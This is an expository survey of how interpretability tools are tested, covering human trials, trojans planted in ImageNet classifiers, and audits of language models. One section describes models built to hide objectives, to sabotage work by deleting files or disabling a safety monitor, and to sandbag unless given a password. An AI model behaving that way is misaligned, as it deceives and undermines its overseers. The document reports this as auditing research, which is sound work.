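Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the synthesised images of Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, the network in which the circuits researchers had studied curve detectors. They studied feature maps, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. Participants saw example images, either synthesised or photographs, some of which excited a feature map strongly and others very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly.

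Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthesised images, and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs, and those who knew about neural networks did no better than laypeople.

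Synthesised images helped a good deal, but the photographs that Borowski and colleagues included as a baseline helped more. The trial also provides some evidence against the charge that the published images worked only because someone had cherry-picked them. Participants did only slightly better on feature maps picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not significant, though with ten people in that experiment a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

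A reader defended synthesised images to Casper by arguing that photographs mix up what a unit responds to with whatever happens to accompany it. Suppose that every photograph that excites a unit shows a dog on grass. The unit might respond to the snout, the fur or the grass, and we can't tell which from the photographs. An optimiser adds only what raises the activation, so if the unit responds to the snout, the synthesised image should show the snout and leave out the grass. Casper agreed only that synthesised images could supplement photographs in this way, and said he had never heard anyone claim that they were simply better.

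Borowski and colleagues answered that any such precision did not show up in people's predictions about natural images, which are what users mostly want explained. Their task was not well suited to finding it, though. One of the two new photographs excited the feature map very strongly and the other hardly at all, so a participant who wrongly believed that the unit responds to grass rather than snouts would still usually pick the right picture. A proper test of the defence would need photographs of snouts without grass and grass without snouts. That difference matters for predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar images, where Casper thought datasets were of no use.

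### Trials with language models

All these experiments used image classifiers and most tested saliency maps, a popular kind of tool, so they are good evidence about such tools but weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability. Even the trial with synthesised images tested only one part of circuits research, and it gave people seconds with each unit. A circuits researcher might spend weeks on a unit and could also use the weights and ablations.

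An easy way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model for one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reported a trial in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations were the model's own words, not an analysis of its activations, so the result doesn't count against interpretability tools. It does show that a reader's confidence is a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

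Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in a trial that did involve an interpretability tool. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they studied how a language model's play changed as it trained on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They ran transcripts of its games through a sparse autoencoder built for another model, Google's Gemma, and looked for features that became more or less common during training. A language model then grouped related features into hypotheses, for example that the player increasingly took on the persona of Napoleon. As a simpler alternative, they had language models summarise the transcripts and propose hypotheses directly.

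Three experts rated 54 of these hypotheses without knowing where each came from, and gave high marks both to the grouped features and to the hypotheses from summaries. Yan and colleagues then tested whether each hypothesis helped a judge tell which of two short excerpts came from earlier in training. At first the judge was another language model. The hypothesis helped significantly for 26 of 29 grouped features and 9 of 20 single features, but for only 3 of the 14 hypotheses from summaries. The sparse autoencoder clearly outperformed a plain reading of the transcripts on this test, though the judges were machines and the autoencoder only tagged text and did not explain the network that produced it.

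The advantage was smaller when people did the judging. Yan and colleagues found that some features helped people, but others that had seemed interesting and useful could be "worse than useless", as could most of the hypotheses from summaries. They believed their study was the first to test with people whether sparse autoencoder features help on a practical task.

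## Planting a flaw and asking people to find it

Adebayo and colleagues put bugs into a dog classifier themselves, so they could tell whether people had judged it correctly. If a researcher claims that a unit in an ordinary network detects snouts, others can test the claim on more photographs, but nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Someone who plants a flaw knows which inputs trigger it and what the network then does, so they can mark an explanation of it right or wrong.

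Casper told Filan that he planted trojans because a researcher can choose almost any trigger and easily check whether someone has found it. He added that searching for a trojan resembles the familiar task of debugging a network that has learned an unintended association. Filan suggested other tests, such as whether a tool can predict that a language model will be good at maths. Casper liked the idea but said that researchers had developed few tools for such questions, whereas many existing tools try to show what makes an image classifier give a certain answer.

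### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

For their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 already trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used data poisoning, tampering with a small share of the images and then training the network for two more passes through the data. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

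| Type of trojan | Trigger, and the label it produces | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji (bullfrog); clownfish (albatross); green star on a wallet (orangutan); strawberry on a red wolf (goose) | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar (vizsla); elephant skin (ice cream); jellybeans on a piggy bank (ruler); wood grain on a ladle (capuchin) | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork (cicada); apple (bucket); sandwich (cellphone); donut (spoonbill) | 31–43% |

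For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. They varied the picture's colours and position and blurred its edges so that the network wouldn't just learn to detect a sharp-edged square. For a style trojan, they redrew whole images in a texture such as jellybeans. Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class of image. For example, a green star on a wallet makes the network classify the image as an orangutan, but the star should have no effect on anything else. To teach the network the difference, they also pasted stars into other images and left those labels unchanged.

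Casper and colleagues thought the natural-feature trojans, which needed no image editing, might be the most realistic. To plant the fork trojan, they used an object detector to find training images that contained a fork, which is not one of ImageNet's classes. They relabelled some of these, about one in every 1,500 training images, as "cicada". After the extra training, the network classified 30.8% of new pictures containing a fork as "cicada".

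Casper and colleagues then gave each tool the network and the label "cicada", with no mention of forks. Each tool made 100 images meant to push the network toward that label, and the researchers kept the ten that did so best. A hundred people looked at those ten images and chose what they most resembled from a list of eight words, including "fork". The other seven words named things similar in colour or meaning, to make the question moderately hard. Someone who guessed at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

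Filan found it odd to expect this to work. If a network learned "dog" mostly from pictures of dogs, plus a few pictures of his own grinning face with the same label, then a tool that looks for the most dog-like image should draw a dog. Similarly, a tool could give a good account of what the network takes for a cicada without ever drawing a fork. Casper agreed that such methods would probably miss the most insidious faults, because no search covers every possible image.

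### How the tools did

Casper and colleagues tested the 16 saliency tools separately, on 100 images containing the patch triggers. They used the ResNet-50 and a second network, and measured how closely each map matched the true position of the patch. Six tools did better on average than an edge detector used for comparison, but only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, did so consistently. The measure can somewhat understate a map's accuracy, because a network might react to only part of a patch, such as the eyes of the smiley, and an accurate map would then miss the rest, but this is little defense for doing worse than an edge detector.

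The main test was of feature synthesis. Seven of the methods came from earlier work:

- Four were versions of feature visualisation. Two of them synthesised images for the output unit of the target class, and the other two for the ten units in the layer before it that most raised that output.
- TABOR, a security tool, tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger directly.
- The adversarial patch method optimises a small picture that makes the network give the target label wherever someone pastes it.
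- Robust feature-level adversaries do the same through an image generator, so the patches look more like real things. Casper had helped to develop this method.

Casper and colleagues added two methods. One trains the generator itself to produce a family of patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches a collection of 265,457 natural patches for those that produce activations in the network most similar to those of synthetic patches.

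They surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine together. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. TABOR and the two versions of feature visualisation that build an image out of wave patterns did worst. The best single methods were SNAFUE, the two methods using an image generator, and one version of feature visualisation for the output unit. The images from all nine methods together did better still, though not by a statistically significant margin. Nobody reliably recognised a style trojan with any method.

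Synthesising images for several internal units was less helpful than synthesising them for the output unit alone. Casper and colleagues thought this was because units usually recognise a trigger as a group, and because individual units also respond to many things unrelated to the trojan. For circuits research, this is some evidence against trying to learn what a network does by looking at a few of its internal units. But the comparison tests only pictures of units, and the public code the researchers used sometimes failed to produce any picture for the internal ones.

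The most successful methods came from research on adversarial attacks, as Casper and colleagues pointed out. Casper does not see this as a defeat for interpretability. He told Filan that an adversarial input is an interpretation of a network, since it shows something that fools the network. The benchmark counts in favour of interpretability if the term is defined that broadly. If the term covers only explanations of how a network computes its outputs, the benchmark suggests that engineers would do better to attack the network than to examine its parts.

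### What the benchmark can show

The survey compared the methods with each other and with guessing, but not with an engineer working without them. That is fair if the engineer got the network from a stranger and has no images with the triggers, but an engineer with the poisoned training data could do much better. With one in 1,500 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images poisoned, the "cicada" class contained about 850 pictures of forks and at most about 1,300 of actual cicadas. Anyone who looked through that class would quickly notice the forks, much as Bob noticed what was missing from the photographs in Casper's parable.

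Casper and colleagues also noted that they tested only twelve trojans with one style of question, and that people choosing among eight options may pick the right one for a poor reason. They suspected this happened with TABOR, whose images looked like random noise but may have resembled the right answer more than the others. They also warned that poisoning tends to create a very strong association, so finding a trojan "may be a much easier challenge than real-world debugging". This makes the tools' low scores look worse, but they thought it unclear how much failure on the benchmark should count against a tool. Casper told Filan that they used triggers people can see and name largely for convenience, and that this made the trojans less like the faults an attacker would plant.

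Casper and colleagues also tried SNAFUE on flaws that nobody had planted. In a smaller classifier, it found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make the network answer "carton", and that pasting a young child onto a tandem bicycle could make it answer "tricycle". It also found working patches for all nine such attacks that earlier researchers had designed by hand. A person can understand these failures at a glance. SNAFUE was much weaker when the true class and the target class had little in common. When they tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images. When they added the four original trojan patches to SNAFUE's collection, it ranked the right one among its top ten in only two cases.

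The benchmark also needed many people. Casper and colleagues tried replacing them with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but people gave better and more consistent answers. This made the benchmark expensive to repeat, although automatic judges have improved a lot since 2023.

### A competition on the same network

The benchmark became a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe its two challenges in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. In one, entrants had to supply ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans and beat the previous best score of 49%. In the other, they had to identify four secret natural-feature trojans in the same network, using any method.

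Yun and five colleagues set the new record on the 12 trojans by modifying one of the 2023 methods, which trains an image generator to produce patches. People still could not rediscover the style trojans. The organisers noted that, across the original benchmark and the competition, several methods had helped people rediscover all the patch and natural-feature trojans.

Contestants got no list of options for the secret trojans, so a correct guess there means more than a correct answer in the survey.

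| Entry | Spoon makes it answer "lawn mower" | Carrot makes it answer "drum" | Chair makes it answer "coho salmon" | Potted plant makes it answer "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD (Moore and colleagues) | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
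| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Two of the wrong answers support Filan's worry. Boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so SNAFUE had probably found what the network learned from ordinary photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow had the same problem. When they maximised the score for a class, the stronger natural features tended to obscure the trojan, and this still happened to some extent after they changed the objective. Moore and colleagues dealt with it by penalising images that resembled the target class.

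Nicolson's TextCAVs, which got all four right, uses no synthesised images. It takes a word such as "carrot", gets CLIP's numerical representation of it, and converts that into a direction $v$ among the activations of the network under study. If $a$ is the network's activation for an image and $f(a)$ its score for "drum", the network's sensitivity to carrots is

$$S = v \cdot \nabla_a f(a),$$

which measures how much the score for "drum" rises as the activation moves a little in the carrot direction. Nicolson computed this for a long list of words, in the trojaned network and in an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, and looked for words to which only the trojaned one was sensitive. Yun and colleagues also compared the trojaned network's predictions with those of a clean one.

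Both entries that found all four secrets used a sound network for comparison, which was easy to get because anyone can download a classifier trained on ImageNet. An engineer whose own network has learned something wrong from its data usually has no sound version to compare it with, and if she had one she could use it instead. Casper and his co-organisers were modest about the contest, calling trojan discovery "a basic sanity check" for interpretability tools. Several tools now pass that check, except on style trojans, at least when their developers use them.

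### Auditing a language model

A trojan in an image classifier links one object to one label. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried the exercise with a less clearly defined flaw, a hidden objective in a language model. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a misaligned model using a reward model that it could exploit. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and a model that exploits it learns to do whatever earns a high score, including things its developers would not want. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

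Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool contributed. Auditors differ in skill and can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. Anthropic therefore gave the same puzzle to an AI agent, which researchers can run from scratch as often as they like. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

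The agent solved the puzzle in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks through the training data by meaning, were "key to winning". This is good evidence that access to a model's internals can help on at least one model. But Anthropic used this puzzle while developing the agent, which may have inflated the results. The success of semantic search also supports Casper's point about Bob, since it requires access to the training data but no knowledge of the network.

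Some planted flaws show up in conversation. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or switching off a safety monitor, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Bowman, who did not know which models were saboteurs, read the reports and a selection of the transcripts, and sorted all five models correctly within the two hours he had. The agent's own summaries and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of others. The audit's success depended on a person reading the right transcripts, and these saboteurs were easy to catch.

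Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder puzzle in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on tests unless the user gave a password. One did badly on all tasks and the other only on certain ones. A second team had to identify the models that were holding back. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, black-box access, which shows only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to do this. This supports the argument that finding some faults requires looking inside the model, though it does not show that looking inside is enough.

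### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations on AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to, using either a milder or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in over half of the test prompts before this step, and in under 2% after the stronger method.

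An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best additional tools were all black-box. The agent could, for instance, have the model continue plain text instead of answering a question, write the opening words of the model's reply, or make the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The last technique came from the 2025 exercise and may bring out things a model has learned to hide as an assistant. These three tools made no difference by themselves, but they helped when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them and the agent received all the results. Success then rose to 58.0% for continued text, 53.2% for the user's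 messages and 51.6% for the opening words.

Five other tools read or altered the model's activations. Two of them steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, in one case to make it more honest and in the other to make it likelier to confess. The agent could also use a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The average effect of the five depended on how the researchers had made the model:

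| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Effect of the internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder method | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder method | Less than one point either way |
| Documents | Stronger method | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger method | 3.8 points lower |

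Access to the internals helped by about seven points on the easiest models and slightly hurt results on the models with stronger training. Steering for honesty hurt the most, cutting the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools. The autoencoder clearly helped with a task an engineer would care about, but comparing it only with chat would have hidden the fact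 that other tools did better.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent could fail even when a tool gave it the right evidence, which they called the tool-to-agent gap. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The results therefore measure the tools together with a particular, fairly small, investigating model, and the researchers expected that more capable agents might narrow the gap. Three of the internal tools were also at a disadvantage because they used activations on 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances, whereas the successful black-box tools let the agent suggest topics for new prompts.

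Text continuation, a black-box tool, found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on the models that had learned it from documents, presumably because those models would readily write more such documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows which of these models a real misaligned system would resemble.

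### Whether planted flaws are too easy

Casper and colleagues had warned that trojans might be easier to find than ordinary bugs, and the same worry applies to flaws planted in language models. Sheshadri and colleagues pointed out that briefly training a model on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations. A fault that arose over the whole of training might be spread more thinly across them.

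*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) suggests, however, that some interpretability tools may have failed on planted flaws because the planting had damaged the model. The paper examines two published collections of models with planted behaviours. In one, each model has a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught these models to answer only yes or no, and had damaged their general ability to hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. Where the models' general abilities recovered most, the logit lens also improved most at recovering the hidden rule. In the other collection, across 19 models, the success of the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. These results are correlations, and they are strong only for the logit lens.

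The most direct test so far of the tools on natural behaviour went badly. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd things that language models do without anyone having trained them to. They ran models on real user prompts, had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses, and then had an agent edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma misread a line of code that picks a random number and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 tries. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min" but did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 tries.

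Karvonen and colleagues tested whether another AI agent could predict the results of these experiments. The agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a third tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. This was true for both models the team studied and for predictors from three companies. It was still true after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want this result.

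The tools improved the agents' answers in some cases and worsened them in others. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would alter and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. An automated judge found that the third tool's descriptions plainly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

The earlier successes may not have come only from planting the behaviour, because the task was different too. Auditors in the planted exercises had to work out what to look for, and the autoencoder helped them do that with the model that disliked regulation. Karvonen and colleagues' agents were given the behaviour and a possible cause, and only had to say whether the two were connected. They also could not use steering or other interventions, since an agent that could change the model's input or activations might simply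 have run the experiment. Outside the quiz, an engineer with access to the model can run it, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged.

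## Networks whose inner algorithm is known in advance

A researcher who plants a trojan in a network knows only one fact about it. To check a complete explanation of a network, the researcher has to know the whole algorithm it runs. A month before Casper's sequence began, *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) described a way to build networks whose algorithm is known, without training them. Its compiler, also called Tracr, turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer.

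### Compiling a program into weights

A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) in its input. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, and each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. For each position, every head in an attention layer computes a weighted average of values from other positions. An MLP layer applies a small ordinary network to each position separately.

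In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had designed RASP, a programming language with the same two abilities. One kind of RASP instruction applies a function to each position alone, as an MLP layer can. The other kind selects, for each position, the positions that meet some condition and averages their values, as an attention head can. Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

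1. Mark each position with 1 if its token is x, and with 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and lists every value each operation could produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It builds an MLP or attention block for each operation from a library of hand-made parts and arranges the blocks in layers so that each runs after those whose outputs it needs. It also gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, then writes out the weights.

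For this program the list has 14 numbers. Twelve of them describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. The model has four layers, but only the middle two do anything, because the design has to start with an attention layer and the program needs an MLP layer first. For the input "xacx", the two working layers write these values:

| Layer | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
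| MLP layer, the mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention layer, the fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The MLP layer is just a lookup table. The attention head is more interesting. Its weights give a score $s_{ij}$ of 1 if position $i$ selects position $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. A special token at the start of every input scores 1/2, so that a position that selects nothing still has somewhere to look. The head multiplies the scores by 100 and turns them into proportions:

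$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{100 s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{100 s_{ik}}}$$

At the last x, all four letters score 1, so each gets a weight of almost exactly 1/4, while the start token's weight is smaller by a factor of $e^{50}$. The head averages 1, 0, 0 and 1 and writes the result, 1/2, into the place reserved for the fraction.

Sorting requires the model to count, but an attention head can only average. Given 7, 2 and 5, the model must place 7 last because two of the numbers are smaller. Tracr builds a head that attends to the smaller numbers and to the start token, but copies a value of 1 from the start token and nothing from the others. If $w$ numbers are smaller, the head outputs $1/(1+w)$, which is 1/3 for the 7, and the next MLP layer recovers $w$ by inverting that and subtracting 1. A second head then moves each number to its place. Someone who looked only at where the first head attends might conclude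 that it collects the smaller numbers, when it copies nothing from them. Researchers can catch that sort of mistake in a compiled model because they already know its algorithm.

### What compiled models can and can't test

Lindner and colleagues listed several uses for compiled models. Researchers could check a probe's finding that a layer represents a property, because whoever wrote the program knows whether it does. A researcher could also swap a compiled part into a trained network to check that she has understood the part it replaces. Nanda and colleagues had done something like this by hand with their modular addition network, and the network's performance improved. Researchers can also use compiled models to study effects seen in trained networks in isolation, such as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. Lindner and colleagues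 compared existing interpretability research to inventing a microscope without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape.

They also acknowledged the limits. RASP cannot express computations that output probabilities for the next word, as language models do. Tracr stores every variable in a separate place, whereas trained networks probably reuse space. A method might score well on compiled models because their weights are tidy, or fail unfairly because it relies on a property that only trained networks have. They didn't expect anyone to compile a full language model, and wanted readers to treat success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

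The researchers tried to make the compiled model more realistic by training a projection that squeezed the 14 numbers into fewer. With six, the model computed the fraction of x's essentially as well as before. The sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy when compressed, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. It seemed to have changed how it stored each number's target position, from a row of on-off switches to a single quantity. The compressed model was more realistic, but it no longer sorted quite by the method in the program, so the researchers no longer knew exactly what it did.

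### Automated circuit finders on compiled models

In Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compiled models got an early use as test cases. The aim was to automate the most laborious step of circuits research, in which people remove one connection after another to see which ones matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the network's output and works backwards. At each connection it replaces what one part sends to another with what that part would have sent on a corrupted input, one that lacks the pattern under study. It deletes the connection for good if

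$$D(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $G$ is the full network, $H$ is what remains of it so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the connection, $D$ measures how far the outputs differ, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues compared the surviving connections with a previously documented circuit. For the two compiled models, one that computes the fraction of x's and one that reverses a list, the circuit came from the compiler. For three tasks on trained language models, other researchers had worked out the circuit by hand. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the method perfectly separated the circuit's connections from the rest and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing. They ran ACDC once with activations from corrupted inputs and once with zeros instead.

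| Network and task | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled, fraction of x's | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled, reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Trained, indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Trained, choosing a later year | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Trained, completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly, but only when it replaced activations with zeros, and with that setting it performed close to chance on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The likely reason is that most activations in a compiled model are already zero, so a zero switches a part off, while in a trained network zero may be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives. An engineer who tuned ACDC on compiled models would have chosen the wrong setting for a trained one. Conmy and colleagues also had to scramble the positional information in the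 corrupted inputs, because a part that depends only on position gives the same output whatever the tokens are, and ACDC would have removed it.

The ACDC paper also claims that ACDC beat both of its rivals on the list-reversing model, but in the paper's own results with corrupted activations, ACDC scored 0.200 and a method that ranks the model's parts by estimated importance scored 0.577.

The scores on trained networks have a different weakness. They depend on circuits that people had worked out, and Conmy and colleagues pointed out that these probably included some connections that don't matter and missed others that do, so a tool could lose marks for a correct answer. Still, the results are relevant to the complaint about expert labour. A coarse run on the indirect-object task took eight minutes on one graphics processor and returned nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang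 and colleagues had identified. However, ACDC doesn't determine what any head does. A person still has to work that out, and Casper considered it the hard part.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) responded in *InterpBench* to the complaint that compiled weights look nothing like learned ones. They trained ordinary transformers by gradient descent, rather than compressing compiled models, and penalised each network when its internal parts strayed from a known circuit. The benchmark has 86 such networks, 85 with circuits from compiled programs and one with a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

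The training uses swaps like those in causal scrubbing. Take two inputs, $b$ and $s$. Run the compiled model $M^H$ on $b$, but give one of its parts, $V$, the activation it would have had on $s$. Do the same in the new network $M^L$ with the part $\Pi(V)$ that is supposed to play the same role. If the new network really follows the circuit, the two outputs should match, so training reduces

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{Swap}(M^H, b, s, V),\ \text{Swap}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big).$$

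Geiger and colleagues had devised this method in 2022. Gupta and colleagues found that it doesn't constrain the parts of the new network that have no counterpart in the circuit, so those parts can also affect the answers. When they tested networks trained this way, swapping such parts did change the answers. They therefore added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swap a part outside the circuit. A third term rewards correct answers. They trained until, on held-out inputs, every swap inside the circuit had the same effect as in the compiled model and no swap outside it had any effect.

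Gupta and colleagues gave two fairly indirect signs that the new networks are realistic. In the case they plotted, the new network's weights had a distribution much closer to that of a normally trained network than to the compiled model's. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network for 11 tasks and removed the parts it rejected. Accuracy in the new networks then tracked accuracy in the normally trained ones more closely than the compiled models' did. However, replacing a part outside the circuit with zeros can harm the new networks, although replacing it with its average activation does not. Gupta and colleagues admitted that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though researchers already distrust zeros as a test, for the reason that ACDC's scores suggest.

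They then ran five circuit finders on 16 of the networks. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$), although in Conmy and colleagues' comparison it had been hard to tell which was better. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each swap instead of carrying it out, did poorly. A refined version that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

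The gradients in the new networks turned out to be very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to a perfect score, and that would handicap methods that depend on gradients. Edge attribution patching's poor ranking may therefore be due more to how they made the networks than to the method. They left out sparse autoencoders because each network is tiny and does one thing, so there would have been too few features to find. They again treated these networks as a minimum test, claiming that a method that can't recover the circuit in one of them won't give a faithful account of a large language model.

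This work partly answers the complaint that the field had no benchmarks. But these benchmarks compare circuit-finding methods by how well they recover the circuit. An engineer wants the circuit only if it helps her do something else, and none of the scores measure whether it does.

### Casper's hidden rules

Casper set his own test in February 2023. He noted that it resembled some of Lindner and colleagues' ideas, but he trained his networks in the ordinary way and kept secret the program that labeled their training data. Contestants had to use mechanistic tools to recover the program and explain how the network worked.

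For one challenge, he made up a rule that labels about half of the MNIST digits 0 and the other half 1, and trained a small convolutional network on those labels. It got 95.58% of the test images right. For the other, he took pairs of whole numbers between 0 and 113 and labelled each pair 0 or 1 by a second rule. A one-layer transformer trained on half of the pairs got 97.27% of the rest right. He gave some hints, including that one sentence could describe the rule for the digits and that the transformer's mistakes all lay near the curved parts of the boundary between the two labels. He and Nanda offered to give $750 to charity for each solution.

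As far as Casper knew, a solution would be the first time researchers had mechanistically explained a network on a task they had not chosen themselves. He called the challenge "still a toy problem", though a less convenient one than usual, and said he wouldn't be too surprised if someone solved it. He mainly argued that an approach that failed the challenge was unlikely to do much for AI safety.

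Both problems remained unsolved for nearly three months. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn then worked on them during a hackathon and submitted an early version of their solution to the digit problem when it ended. Heimersheim later added two kinds of test, interventions on the network's activations and causal scrubbing. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023) presented the solution, which Casper had confirmed. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* dated it to early May.

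On 25 May Heimersheim, posting as StefanHex, published the pair's second write-up, on the transformer. He and Hobbhahn said they had worked out how the network assigns its labels but had not found Casper's rule. They argued that nobody could reasonably be expected to find it by studying the network, because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted this and marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a further study of the same transformer, quotes his reason, that the pair had made "a strong case that it would not be tractable". Casper was still puzzled that the network had learned the regular, repeating part of the rule very well but went wrong at the curved boundaries, which nobody had explained.

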